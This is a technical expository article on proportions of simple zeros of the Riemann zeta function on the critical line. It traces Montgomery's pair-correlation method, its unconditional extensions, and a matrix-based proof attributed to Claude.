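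Combining this with Conrey's 40.13% for simple zeros of ξ gives a bound for distinct zeros. If all the other zeros of ξ were double, the distinct ones would make up 40.13% + 59.87%/2, or about 70% of N. Higher multiplicities could lower this figure, but the limit on multiple zeros of ξ′ caps the reduction at half of 20.13%, or about 10% of N. So at least 60% of the zeros are distinct. Farmer also used further derivatives to get a higher figure.

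### A proof without a mollifier

Claude's 2026 proof builds on Montgomery's 1973 study of the differences between zeros, which had assumed the Riemann hypothesis. It does not use a mollifier or estimate the size of ζ near the line. It also doesn't need a bound like Bohr and Landau's on the number of zeros far from the line, or a region of the critical strip known to contain no zeros.

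## Montgomery's two thirds and why it needed the Riemann hypothesis

Montgomery's *The Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Zeta Function* (1973) is about the distances between zeros, and his bound for simple zeros was an application of that work. Goldston and Suriajaya point out that nobody had previously proved that ζ has infinitely many simple zeros, even under the Riemann hypothesis. Montgomery could cite only two earlier pieces of evidence that zeros are simple: a computation of the first 3,500,000 zeros, all of them simple and on the line, and Selberg's theorem on sign changes. Selberg's theorem shows that a positive proportion of zeros are on the line and have odd multiplicity, but not that they are simple, because Z also changes sign at triple zeros.

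### A sum over pairs of zeros

Assume for now that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so that every zero is 1/2 + iγ. List the heights between T and 2T, repeating each as often as its multiplicity, so that the list has N entries. For two entries γ and γ′ put x = (γ − γ′) · log T, which is 2π when they are one average gap apart. Montgomery weighted each pair by the Fejér kernel,

K(x) = (sin(x/2) / (x/2))², with K(0) = 1.

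This is never negative, and it is large only for pairs that are close together. It is 0.41 at half an average gap and 0 at exactly one gap, and beyond that it stays below 0.05. Montgomery proved that

Σ K((γ − γ′) log T) = (4/3 + o(1)) N,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of entries, including each entry paired with itself.

If the heights were evenly spaced, K would vanish for every pair of different entries and the sum would be about N. If they were scattered independently at random, the sum would be about 2N. The factor for the zeros, 4/3, is between 1 and 2 because the zeros cluster less than random points do.

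To get 4/3, Montgomery first studied the more general sum

F(α) = (1/N) Σ T^(iα(γ − γ′)) w(γ − γ′), where w(u) = 4/(4 + u²),

and found that for α between 0 and 1 and large T it is close to T^(−2α) · log T + α. The Fejér kernel is the average of T^(iα(γ − γ′)) over α from −1 to 1, with weight 1 − |α|. The sum over pairs is therefore N times the same average of F. The first term of F is a narrow spike at α = 0, which contributes 1. The second contributes 2∫α(1 − α) dα from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. The extra factor w makes no difference in the end, because it is close to 1 for nearby zeros, and for distant ones K is already of the order of 1/log² T.

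More generally, the kernel K(αx) gives 1/α + α/3 in place of 4/3, for any α up to 1. A kernel twice as wide (α = 1/2) gives 13/6, which is more than 2 and so too large to be useful, as the next step shows.

### From pairs to simple zeros

Since no term of the sum is negative, leaving some out can only make it smaller. Leave out every pair with different heights. Each remaining pair has K(0) = 1, so the sum now just counts pairs. A zero of multiplicity m fills m places in the list and so forms m² ordered pairs with itself. Hence

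Σ m² ≤ (4/3 + o(1)) N,

where the sum runs over distinct zeros, while Σ m over the same zeros is exactly N.

For a simple zero, m² equals 2m − 1. For any other zero, m² is at least 2m. Adding this up over the distinct zeros gives Σ m² ≥ 2N − Nˢ, where Nˢ is the number of simple zeros, and therefore

Nˢ ≥ 2N − Σ m² ≥ (2/3 − o(1)) N.

Summaries of the argument often quote only the inequality m² ≥ 2m − 1, which is (m − 1)² ≥ 0 rearranged. This alone is slightly too weak. It subtracts 1 for every distinct zero, whether simple or not, and so proves only that two thirds of the zeros are distinct. Lamzouri avoids this problem by summing 2 − m over all N entries of the list. A simple zero contributes 1 to this sum, a double zero 0, and a zero of higher multiplicity a negative amount.

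A better inequality for counting distinct zeros is m² ≥ 3m − 2. It is equivalent to (m − 1)(m − 2) ≥ 0, which is true for every whole number m but fails between 1 and 2. Summing over the distinct zeros gives Σ m² ≥ 3N − 2N_d, so N_d is at least (3 − 4/3)/2 = 5/6 of N. Claude's paper attributes this step to *Simple Zeros of the Riemann Zeta-Function*, by Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek.

The table applies both inequalities to possible lists of twelve zeros, for which 4N/3 is 16.

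| Multiplicities | Σ m² | Simple zeros | Bound 2N − Σ m² | Distinct zeros | Bound (3N − Σ m²)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twelve 1s | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ten 1s, one 2 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| eight 1s, two 2s | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| nine 1s, one 3 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| six 1s, three 2s | 18 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Montgomery's bound excludes the last two rows. In the row with two double zeros, Σ m² equals the bound, and exactly two thirds of the zeros are simple and five sixths are distinct, so Σ m² ≤ 4N/3 alone cannot give better fractions. The row with a triple zero has more simple zeros than the row with two double zeros, but the bound excludes it because a triple zero forms nine pairs.

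The same steps work with any kernel that is never negative, equals 1 at 0 and uses only the values of F between −1 and 1. Montgomery and Taylor's kernel lowers 4/3 to 1.3275, which gives the 67.25%.

### Where the hypothesis enters

Montgomery's calculation of F starts from a version of the explicit formula in which the zeros near a given height t count most. Montgomery squared the absolute value of each side and integrated over t. Squaring the sum over zeros produces pairs of zeros, and the other side becomes the mean square of a sum over primes. Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2023), in *An unconditional Montgomery Theorem for Pair Correlation of Zeros*, stress that this prime side does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis and that Montgomery had already evaluated it unconditionally.

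Montgomery used the hypothesis in two ways on the zero side. It makes the differences between zeros vertical, so K takes a real argument and its value cannot be negative. It also ensures that two zeros at the same height are the same zero, so counting pairs at equal height gives Σ m².

Without the hypothesis, the difference ρ − ρ′ can have a real part, β − β′. The kernel is then

K = (sinh(z/2) / (z/2))², with z = (ρ − ρ′) log T and sinh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y))/2.

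When both zeros are on the line, z is purely imaginary and this is the same kernel as before. Off the line, sinh grows exponentially. The next table gives some values at T = 10¹², where the average gap is about 0.23.

| Real parts of the two zeros | Difference in height | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | half an average gap | 0.41 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | none | 517 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | half an average gap | −406 |

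The last value is a real part because adding the terms for the mirror images cancels the imaginary parts. At T = 10¹⁰⁰, the 517 becomes about 10³⁶.

If two off-line pairs lie half an average gap apart in height, each with real parts 0.3 and 0.7, their four zeros form sixteen ordered pairs. The eight at equal height add up to about 2,070, but all sixteen add up to only 446, because the eight at different heights have a large negative sum. Leaving those out therefore makes the total larger, and Montgomery's argument works only if it gets smaller. The total over all zeros may still be 4N/3, but it is no longer an upper bound for the terms that remain.

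Lamzouri explains why no kernel can avoid negative terms for zeros at arbitrary positions. Such a kernel would need a non-negative real part at every complex number. The kernels used in this method are analytic in the whole complex plane, and the only ones that meet this condition are constants. If K meets it, then e^(−K) is analytic everywhere and never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so by Liouville's theorem e^(−K) is constant, and therefore K is too. A constant kernel gives every pair of zeros the same weight, however far apart they are, so it doesn't help single out pairs at equal height.

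### The evaluation without the hypothesis

Farzad Aryan took the first step towards removing the hypothesis in *On an extension of the Landau-Gonek formula* (2019, published in a journal in 2022). The paper proves Montgomery's formula with 1/α + α/3 for the complex differences ρ − ρ′, without assuming anything about where the zeros are. It uses a smooth weight to select zeros near height T. However, the terms can now be negative, so the formula alone doesn't imply anything about simple zeros.

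To get back to two thirds, Aryan assumed a zero-density hypothesis, which limits how many zeros can be far from the line. For each σ greater than 1/2, it bounds the number of zeros up to height T with real part above σ by a constant times T^(2 − 2σ)/(log T)^B, for some B greater than 4. As σ approaches 1/2, this becomes T/(log T)^B, a negligible share of all the zeros. The hypothesis therefore already implies that almost every zero is on the line, and Aryan concludes only that two thirds of them are simple.

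Aryan also noticed, using a different kernel, that a zero off the line adds a large positive term to the sum over pairs, and that only zeros very close to it can offset this term. The total is limited, so the Riemann hypothesis cannot have many counterexamples unless they cluster. The two off-line pairs that cancel above are an example of such a cluster. Aryan called the assumption that zeros don't cluster "somehow a troublesome condition", since nobody knows how to rule clusters out.

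Baluyot and colleagues then evaluated F itself without the hypothesis. They replaced i(γ − γ′) with ρ − ρ′ throughout, so each term of the sum is T^(α(ρ − ρ′)) times 4/(4 − (ρ − ρ′)²). The new F is still real and nonnegative, although its individual terms need not be, and for α between 0 and 1 it follows the same formula as Montgomery's. Their proof is nearly identical to his. The main extra work is to bound the terms for pairs in which a zero lies outside the chosen range of heights, since these terms can be large if the zeros are far from the line. They did this using a known zero-free region near σ = 1. The formula for F then gives the sum over pairs for a whole class of kernels, not only Fejér's.

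They used this freedom to choose a kernel due to Kai-Man Tsang, whose real part is positive whenever |β − β′| is less than 1/log T. If all zeros with heights between T^(3/8) and T lie within 1/(2 log T) of the critical line, every term has a positive real part and Montgomery's steps still work. At T = 10¹², this condition confines the real parts of the zeros to the range from 0.482 to 0.518. Tsang's kernel gives a larger total than Fejér's, so the proven minimum proportion of simple zeros drops from two thirds to 61.7%. Baluyot and colleagues proved the same bound under a density hypothesis that allows a negligible share of the zeros outside this region.

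In 2023 they believed that the method could give no information about whether zeros are exactly on the line, and they said so in a remark.

### Zeros at the same height

That remark turned out to be wrong. Goldston and Suriajaya write that "for 50 years it never seemed to occur to anyone", including Goldston himself, to think seriously about Montgomery's proof without the Riemann hypothesis. They and their co-authors spent almost two years weakening the hypothesis before they saw the connection with zeros on the line. In their view, one has to consider what the sum over pairs would contain if the hypothesis were false, not just stop assuming that it is true.

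If the Riemann hypothesis were false, some zeros would form off-line pairs. The two zeros in such a pair have equal height, so they form four ordered equal-height pairs when each is paired with itself and with the other. A double zero on the line also contributes four. An upper bound on the number of equal-height pairs therefore limits the number of zeros off the line as well as the number of multiple zeros.

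They prove that if the number of ordered pairs of zeros at equal height is at most (C + o(1))N for some constant C less than 2, then at least a proportion 2 − C of the zeros are both simple and on the critical line.

The number theorist Kannan Soundararajan suggested a version of the proof that takes only a few lines. For a zero at height γ, let H, the horizontal multiplicity, be the number of zeros at that height, counted with multiplicity. Adding up H over all N zeros gives the number of equal-height pairs, so the sum of 2 − H is at least (2 − C − o(1))N. Only zeros with H = 1 contribute a positive amount, namely 1 each, so there are at least (2 − C − o(1))N of them. Each is simple, and each lies on the critical line, because otherwise its mirror image would be a second zero at the same height.

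This is Montgomery's step with H in place of m. In the example of twelve zeros, we can replace each of the two double zeros with a pair of simple zeros off the line. There are still 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 equal-height pairs, and two thirds of the zeros are still both simple and on the line. All twelve zeros are now simple.

Other combinations of H give further bounds. If H = 1, the zero is both simple and on the line. If H = 2, the zeros at that height are either a double zero on the line or a pair of simple zeros off it, so each has one of the two properties. For larger H, 3 − H is zero or negative, so every zero has at least 3 − H of the two properties. Summing over the zeros shows that the share of simple zeros and the share on the line average at least (3 − C)/2, which is 5/6 for C = 4/3. A multiple zero off the line requires H to be at least 4, since its mirror image has the same multiplicity.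 From this Soundararajan deduced that at least (4 − C)/3 of the zeros, or 8/9 for C = 4/3, are simple or on the line. Lamzouri's unconditional bounds of 83.62% and 88.76% are of the same two kinds.

The theorem leaves open how to find a suitable C. Methods that go back to Selberg do give some value unconditionally, but it is much larger than 2 and therefore useless here. Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture would give the smallest possible value, C = 1. It predicts how many pairs of zeros lie within any given multiple of the average gap of each other, leaving out pairs at equal height:

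number of pairs with 0 < γ − γ′ ≤ λ · 2π/log T ≈ N ∫ (1 − (sin πu / πu)²) du, with u from 0 to λ.

The conjecture is only about the vertical distances between zeros. But *Pair Correlation Conjecture for the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta-function I* (2025), by Goldston, Suriajaya, Junghun Lee and Jordan Schettler, proves that if it is true, the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the critical line tends to 100%. The proof also uses an unconditional result of Akio Fujii's, which limits how much the number of zeros in a short interval can fluctuate. Many extra pairs of zeros at equal height would make that number fluctuate more than Fujii's result allows.

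### Zeros in a narrow box

A less sweeping assumption also gives a C below 2. Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2025), in *Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function I*, assumed that for all large T, every zero with height between T and 2T satisfies

|β − 1/2| < b/(2 log T).

With b = 0.3185, they proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and exactly on the line. With b = 0.001, the proportion rises to 67.25%. At T = 10¹², the condition with b = 0.3185 allows real parts between about 0.494 and 0.506, so on its own it would allow every zero to be slightly off the line. The conclusion still follows because an off-line pair adds four equal-height pairs, however close its two zeros are to the line.

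Goldston (2025) describes the result on *The Dan Goldston Website* as a way to "push" zeros onto the line. He also reports that journals quickly rejected both this paper and the one on the pair correlation conjecture. The referees' main reasons were that the papers were relatively simple, with easily stated results and short proofs.

The proof with b = 0.3185 relies on Tsang's kernel and a fair amount of computation. Goldston and Suriajaya (2026), in *Zeta Zeros in a Narrow Vertical Box*, found a simpler argument for the case in which b tends to 0 as T grows, so that the distance of every zero from the line is o(1/log T). It needs only the Fejér kernel:

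1. Start from the unconditional formula, in which the kernel at the complex differences adds up to (4/3 + o(1))N.
2. Replace each complex difference by its vertical part. In the box, the real part of z is less than b in absolute value, so the kernel barely changes. A bound that Selberg published in 1946 shows that all the changes together come to at most a constant times bN, which is o(N).
3. All the arguments are now real, so no term is negative. Leave out the pairs at different heights, as Montgomery did. This gives C = 4/3, and their theorem gives two thirds.

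The necessary results were all in print by 1978. Goldston and Suriajaya conclude that nothing fundamental ever prevented mathematicians from using Montgomery's method to find zeros on the line by assuming a narrow box instead of the Riemann hypothesis.

Step 2 fails for zeros further from the critical line. At a fixed distance from the line, the real part of z grows with log T, and the kernel grows like a power of T. Before August 2026 nobody could exclude such zeros, or show that they were few enough to ignore. Goldston and Suriajaya had shown that if someone could remove the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's proof altogether, two thirds of the zeros would be simple and on the critical line.

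Claude's paper credits these authors with posing the question it answers. The proof keeps the whole sum, including the negative terms, and writes it as the squared norm of a matrix. It does not make the terms positive or single out the pairs at equal height.

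## Turning the zeros into a matrix

Claude's proof replaces Montgomery's term-by-term treatment of the pairs of zeros with a single symmetric matrix, G, and works with its eigenvalues. Each zero on the critical line adds a non-negative piece to G, while each off-line pair adds a piece with at most one positive eigenvalue, however far from the line its zeros are.

### Weil's form

Take smooth functions f and g, possibly complex-valued, that vanish outside a finite interval. As in the explicit formula, put z = (ρ − 1/2)/i for each zero, which is the height γ for a zero on the line and a complex number otherwise. Let a star denote the complex conjugate. Weil's form is

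W(f, g) = Σ m · f̂(z) · ĝ(z\*)\*

where the sum runs over the distinct nontrivial zeros and m is the multiplicity of each. It resembles an inner product of f and g. But an inner product of a function with itself is never negative, whereas W(f, f), though always real, may be.

For a zero on the line, z and z\* are the same number, so the zero contributes m|f̂(γ)|² to W(f, f), which is never negative. The two zeros in an off-line pair have values z and z\*, and together they contribute

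2m · Re( f̂(z) · f̂(z\*)\* ).

If f̂ is 1 at both points, this is 2m. If f̂ is 1 at one and −1 at the other, it is −2m.

Weil's criterion states that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when W(f, f) is never negative, whatever the test function f. One direction is now clear: if every zero is on the line, W(f, f) is a sum of non-negative terms. For the converse, suppose there is an off-line pair at height γ₀. We can then build a test function for which W(f, f) is negative:

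1. Start with a smooth, even, non-negative bump of total area 1, and multiply it by e^(iγ₀u) so that its transform is centred on height γ₀. At both zeros of the pair the transform is an average of values of cosh, so it is at least 1. At zeros far from γ₀ it is smaller than 1/2.
2. Convolve n copies of this function. The transform is now the n-th power of the old one, so the total contribution of the far zeros becomes negligible as n grows, while the value at the pair stays at least 1.
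3. Only finitely many other zeros remain near γ₀. Taking a suitable combination of derivatives multiplies the transform by a polynomial. Choose one that is zero at all of these nearby zeros, 1 at one member of the pair and −1 at the other.

The pair now contributes −2m or less, and everything else adds up to almost nothing.

The criterion is useful because the explicit formula lets us compute W(f, g) from the primes. If f and g vanish outside the same interval of length L, only the prime powers up to e^L enter the formula. If L is less than log 2 (about 0.69), none do. Yoshida proved in 1992 that W(f, f) is positive for all nonzero functions f on a sufficiently short interval. Proving this for every interval would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

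Bombieri's *Remarks on Weil’s quadratic functional in the theory of prime numbers, I* (2000) gave another proof of Yoshida's theorem and then studied finite pieces of the form, which are ordinary matrices. Bombieri proved that if the hypothesis is false but only finitely many zeros are off the line, a large enough finite piece has exactly half as many negative eigenvalues as there are off-line zeros, one for each off-line pair. For example, a zero at 0.7 + 1000i would come with its three mirror images. These four zeros form two pairs, so they would give two negative eigenvalues.

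Other work also uses finite pieces of Weil's form. *Zeta Spectral Triples* (2025), for instance, restricts the form to the span of finitely many functions on an interval. Claude's paper credits Bombieri with the link between negative eigenvalues and off-line pairs, but its proof counts positive eigenvalues. The paper cites no earlier work that combines this count, or the rank, with the squared norm of the matrix.

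### One window, about N frequencies

To get a matrix from the form, one has to choose finitely many test functions. Claude's proof starts from a single window φ, a real, even function that vanishes outside the interval from −L/2 to L/2, where L = log(T/2π). Multiplying the window by e^(iαu) shifts its transform by α, so the shifted window responds mainly to zeros with heights near α. The proof uses the frequencies

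α_k = T + 2πk/L, for k = 0, 1, 2, …, d − 1,

where d is LT/2π rounded down to a whole number, so that they run from T to just below 2T. The spacing 2π/L is the average gap between zeros near height T, about 0.24 at T = 10¹². There is therefore roughly one test function per zero. At T = 1000 the rule gives 806 functions for about 868 zeros, because the zeros are a little denser towards 2T. At T = 10¹² there are 98.5% as many functions as zeros, and the ratio tends to 1. (The revised paper understates the difference, giving it as O(L) when it is about 0.06T. This slip doesn't affect the proof, since 0.06T is still negligible compared with N.) Anthropic's informal note for experts, *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, makes the two numbers equal by using a slightly longer window.

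The entry of G in row j and column k is the value of Weil's form for the j-th and k-th test functions, divided by a constant:

G_jk = (1/c) Σ m · φ̂(z − α_j) · φ̂(z − α_k), where c = L ∫ φ(u)² du.

No conjugates appear here because φ is real and even, so φ̂(z\*)\* = φ̂(z). The sum includes only zeros with heights between T − √T and 2T + √T. The margins of √T at each end help separate the matrix from distant zeros. At T = 10¹², they contain only about two zeros for every million between T and 2T.

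It is convenient to collect the numbers that belong to one zero in a vector. Let v be the vector with entries φ̂(z − α_k)/√c, one for each test function. Then vvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is v_j v_k, and

G = Σ m · vvᵀ.

### The sampling identity

The constant c makes the vector of a zero on the line have length 1, or very nearly. Let v and v′ be the vectors of two zeros with values z and z′, and for the moment extend the grid of frequencies to all whole numbers k, positive and negative. Then the sum of the products of their entries is exactly

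vᵀv′ = ∫ φ(u)² e^(−iu(z − z′)) du / ∫ φ(u)² du.

This is the sampling identity, and it holds for complex z and z′ as well as real ones. The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two zeros, and it is 1 when the zeros are the same. We call this value the overlap of the two zeros.

The proof uses Poisson summation, a standard formula for summing a function over an evenly spaced grid. With grid spacing h, the sum equals 1/h times the sum of the function's Fourier transform at the multiples of 2π/h. The function here is φ̂(z − s) φ̂(z′ − s), where s runs over the grid. Each factor comes from a window of length L and contains only frequencies from −L/2 to L/2, so their product contains only frequencies from −L to L. With h = 2π/L, the multiples of 2π/h are the multiples of L. The transform is zero at ±L and beyond, so only the term at 0 is left, and this term is the right-hand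 side of the identity.

A wider grid spacing would add terms to the sum, an error called aliasing. The spacing 2π/L is the widest that avoids aliasing for every window of length L. It also gives about as many test functions as zeros, so the matrix is just large enough to have a separate direction for nearly every zero.

When the window is flat, equal to 1 throughout the interval, a zero on the line and x grid steps above α₀ gives v the entry sin(π(x − k))/(π(x − k)) for α_k, or 1 when x = k. The table gives the entries for the grid points nearest the zero, for three values of x.

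| Position of the zero | Entry at k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Squares of these four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1/4 | −0.18 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0.95 |
| x = 1/2 | −0.21 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.21 | 0.90 |

The squares in each row add up to exactly 1 over the whole grid. The weight of a zero between two grid points is spread over several test functions, but the total stays the same.

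### Why the window needs smooth edges

A flat window with sharp edges also satisfies the sampling identity, but it lets distant zeros interfere. The explicit formula sums over all the zeros, so the matrix calculated from primes is G plus a remainder. The remainder comes from zeros outside the chosen range of heights, including all those below the real axis, and the proof has to show that it is negligible.

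This would be easy for zeros on the line, but off the line the window's transform can be very large. At distance y from the line, it can grow by a factor of up to e^(yL/2). Since y is always less than 1/2, this factor is below (T/2π)^(1/4), which is about 630 at T = 10¹². The squares that enter the matrix can therefore be about 400,000 times larger than for a zero on the line. Nobody could rule out zeros that far from the line, so the window's transform has to fall off quickly enough to compensate.

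The window's transform at a distance r in height falls off only like 1/r if the window has sharp edges, but at least as fast as 1/r² if the window rises smoothly from zero at each end. Claude's proof uses a smooth ramp of length 1 at each end. Zeros outside the range are at least √T away from every grid frequency, apart from a small effect at the edges, so with the faster decay the absolute values of the remainder's eigenvalues add up to at most a constant times 1/√T. With a sharp-edged window, the same estimate grows at least like √T.

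The ramps keep their length while the window grows with T, so smoothing changes the final constants only by amounts of order 1/L, which tend to zero. Smoothing also means that the shifted copies of the window are no longer perpendicular to each other as functions, as they would be for a flat window with sharp edges. Claude notes in the first version that replacing them with a perpendicular set would be a mistake, because some combinations of the smoothed copies nearly cancel and would have to be multiplied by very large factors. The proof avoids this by working with the matrix as it stands.

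### What each zero adds

For a zero on the critical line, all the entries of v are real. If x is any real vector, then the value of vvᵀ at x is

xᵀ(vvᵀ)x = (v · x)²,

which is never negative. The matrix vvᵀ has rank one, since it sends every vector to a multiple of v. Its trace is the sum of the squares of the entries of v. Over the whole infinite grid these squares add up to 1, and the actual grid leaves some of them out, so the trace is at most 1. It is close to 1 except for zeros near the two ends of the range. A zero of multiplicity m adds m · vvᵀ, which still has rank one but has a trace of up to m.

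For an off-line pair, the vectors of the two zeros are complex conjugates of each other. Write them as a + ib and a − ib, with real vectors a and b. When the two matrices vvᵀ are added, the imaginary parts cancel and the result is

2m(aaᵀ − bbᵀ).

The pair contributes 2m(a · x)² − 2m(b · x)² at x. The first term is never negative and the second is never positive, so the pair adds at most one positive and one negative direction. The informal note calls this a hyperbolic plane.

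The minus sign comes from multiplying v by its transpose vᵀ without taking complex conjugates. With conjugates, each zero would give a non-negative matrix, and the difference between zeros on and off the line would disappear. But the explicit formula could not evaluate that matrix, because the formula applies only to analytic functions of z, and |φ̂(z)|² is not analytic. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude's account of its own runs, records that one of the model instances checking the argument pointed this out.

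Now collect the pieces. Let P be the sum of those from zeros on the line and Q the sum of those from off-line pairs, so that

G = P + Q.

The matrix P has no negative eigenvalues. Its rank is at most the number of distinct zeros on the line, because each of them adds a rank-one matrix, and its trace is at most the number of zeros on the line counted with multiplicity. The remaining step is to bound the number of positive eigenvalues of Q.

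### Inertia, and why overlap does no harm

The vectors of neighbouring zeros overlap, so one cannot read off the eigenvalues of G zero by zero. For a flat window, two simple zeros on the line that are half a grid step apart have an overlap of 0.64. They give eigenvalues of 1.64 and 0.36, where two perpendicular vectors would give 1 and 1. G is built from about as many zeros as test functions, so such overlaps affect a large share of its eigenvalues.

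A change of coordinates can change the sizes of a symmetric matrix's eigenvalues, but not how many are positive or how many are negative. This is Sylvester's law of inertia. For example, substituting x = 3w turns x² − y² into 9w² − y². The eigenvalues change from 1 and −1 to 9 and −1, but there is still one positive and one negative.

Claude's proof uses an extension of this law that also covers substitutions that lose information. Suppose there are p off-line pairs. Number them from 1 to p, and for a vector x work out the two numbers s_j = a_j · x and t_j = b_j · x for each pair. The value of Q at x is then

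2m₁(s₁² − t₁²) + 2m₂(s₂² − t₂²) + … + 2m_p(s_p² − t_p²).

If all 2p numbers could vary freely, this expression would have exactly p positive directions, one for each s_j. The numbers depend on x and may be related to one another, but this cannot add positive directions. Suppose Q is positive at every nonzero vector in some k-dimensional space. No nonzero x in that space can have every s_j and t_j equal to zero, because Q would then be zero at x. Different vectors in the space therefore give different lists of numbers, and these lists form a k-dimensional space on which the expression is positive. This is possible only if k is at most p, so Q has at most p positive eigenvalues.

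The proof doesn't require the vectors to be perpendicular, or even independent. It still works if an off-line pair has the same height as a zero on the line, if a pair is so close to the line that its two vectors nearly coincide, or if several pairs lie close together. In Montgomery's sum, two off-line pairs half an average gap apart produced large negative terms that cancelled most of the positive ones. The same cancellation changes the sizes of Q's eigenvalues, but two pairs still cannot give Q a third positive eigenvalue.

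The first version of the paper reports numerical tests of these counts with invented zeros, using 436 test functions for heights between 600 and 1200. Claude placed an off-line pair at the height of each of 511 actual zeros. The matrix had 420 positive eigenvalues when the pairs were 0.2 from the line and 361 when they were 0.45 from it, both below the limit of 511. A stricter test combined 255 zeros on the line with 128 off-line pairs. The limit was 255 + 128 = 383, and the matrix had 364 positive eigenvalues.

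The proof gets its advantage from a mismatch between two counts. An off-line pair accounts for at least two of the N zeros, but it gives Q at most one positive eigenvalue. Since the zeros on the line account for at least the trace of P, it follows that

trace of P + 2 · (positive index of Q) ≤ N + O(√T log T),

where the error term allows for the zeros in the margins. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the decision to keep the positive and negative parts together, in a matrix that need not be diagonal, as in some sense the step that made the result possible.

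### The eigenvalues of an off-line pair

The sampling identity also gives the size of the two eigenvalues. Take a simple off-line pair at distance y from the line, with real parts 1/2 + y and 1/2 − y. Assume that the window is flat and that the pair is far enough from the ends of the range for the missing part of the grid to be negligible. Let v be the vector of one zero and v\* the vector of the other.

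The overlap of each zero with itself is 1, so vᵀv and v\*ᵀv\* are both 1. For the overlap between the two zeros, the difference z − z′ in the identity is −2iy or 2iy, depending on the order, and either way

S = vᵀv\* = (1/L) ∫ e^(2yu) du = sinh(yL)/(yL),

with the integral running from −L/2 to L/2. Now multiply the sum v + v\* by the pair's matrix:

(vvᵀ + v\*v\*ᵀ)(v + v\*) = v(1 + S) + v\*(S + 1) = (1 + S)(v + v\*).

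So 1 + S is an eigenvalue. The same calculation for the difference gives

(vvᵀ + v\*v\*ᵀ)(v − v\*) = v(1 − S) + v\*(S − 1) = (1 − S)(v − v\*),

and the other eigenvalue is 1 − S. These are the eigenvalues of the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, b) and (b, 1) from the background on linear algebra, with b = S. Since sinh x is larger than x for every positive x, S is greater than 1 whenever the pair is off the line, and 1 − S is negative.

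For two simple zeros on the line, the eigenvalues are likewise 1 plus and 1 minus the overlap between the zeros. But this overlap is a value of sin x / x, whose absolute value is at most 1, so neither eigenvalue is negative. The table compares the two cases.

| Two zeros | Overlap | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| on the line, one grid step apart | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| on the line, half a grid step apart | 0.64 | 1.64 and 0.36 |
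| at the same point of the line (yL = 0) | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| off-line pair, yL = 0.16 | 1.004 | 2.004 and −0.004 |
| off-line pair, yL = 1 | 1.18 | 2.18 and −0.18 |
| off-line pair, yL = 3 | 3.34 | 4.34 and −2.34 |
| off-line pair, yL = 5.16 | 16.86 | 17.86 and −15.86 |

From top to bottom, the rows could describe two zeros that move towards each other along the line, meet, then leave it on opposite sides. The smaller eigenvalue falls to 0 when they meet and becomes negative as soon as they leave the line. At T = 10¹², where L is 25.8, yL = 1 corresponds to real parts of about 0.46 and 0.54, and yL = 3 to about 0.38 and 0.62. The last row is a pair with real parts 0.3 and 0.7.

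In every row the eigenvalues add up to 2, the number of zeros. The sampling identity gives vᵀv = 1 for complex z as well as real z, so each zero adds 1 to the trace of G whether or not it is on the line, apart from effects at the ends of the range. These effects are harder to control for zeros off the line, because the omitted terms are squares of complex numbers and needn't be positive. The smoothed window decays fast enough to keep these effects small, and the trace of G differs from N by at most a constant times √T log² T.

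The sum of the squared eigenvalues, by contrast, depends strongly on the distance from the line. It equals 2 + 2S², which is 4 for a double zero but 24.3 when yL = 3. The term S² is the Fejér kernel from Montgomery's sum, evaluated for the two zeros of the pair with L in place of log T. More generally, the squared norm of G is the sum of (vᵀv′)² over all ordered pairs of zeros, so for a flat window it is essentially Montgomery's sum.

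Other windows give the same formulas with a different S. It becomes the average of cosh(2yu) over the window, weighted by φ(u)², and is still greater than 1 for every off-line pair. The cosine-shaped window gives more weight to the middle of the interval, where cosh is smaller, so at yL = 3 S is 3.15 instead of 3.34.

The older narrow-box condition can also be stated in terms of S. For small yL, S is approximately 1 + (yL)²/6, so it is close to 1 exactly when y is small compared with 1/L. Goldston and Suriajaya had to assume that every zero is this close to the line. Even in the wider box with b = 0.3185, yL is below 0.16 and S is below 1.005. An off-line pair in such a box has eigenvalues close to 2 and 0, which are those of a double zero on the line, so Montgomery's argument can treat the pair as a double zero. In Claude's proof S can have any size, because even a pair with S = 16.86 gives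 Q at most one positive eigenvalue.

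## Measuring the matrix from the prime numbers

Claude's proof needs the trace and the squared norm of G. One can calculate both from the prime numbers without knowing where any zero lies. For the flat window, the trace is (1 + o(1))N and the squared norm is (4/3 + o(1))N.

### A density built from primes

The explicit formula equates a sum over zeros with a sum over prime powers plus smooth terms. Claude's revised paper rewrites the whole prime side as a single integral. If F is even, then F(log n) = (1/2π) ∫ F̂(τ) cos(τ log n) dτ, so each prime power contributes the integral of F̂ against a cosine wave. For any F that vanishes outside the interval from −log X to log X, this gives

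Σ m F̂(z) = ∫ F̂(τ) ν(τ) dτ, where ν(τ) = μ(τ) + P(τ) + Π(τ).

The smooth part μ is the average number of zeros per unit of height, close to (1/2π) · log(τ/2π). The prime part is

P(τ) = −(1/π) Σ (Λ(n)/√n) cos(τ log n), with n running up to X.

The pole part comes from the point s = 1, where ζ is infinite:

Π(τ) = (1/π) Re( X^(1/2 + iτ) / (1/2 + iτ) ).

The function ν acts as a density of zeros, blurred because it uses only the prime powers up to X. Even with X = 10, which leaves just seven prime powers, ν is much larger at the two lowest zeros than halfway between them.

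| Height τ | μ | P | Π | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.13 (first zero) | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 17.58 (halfway) | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
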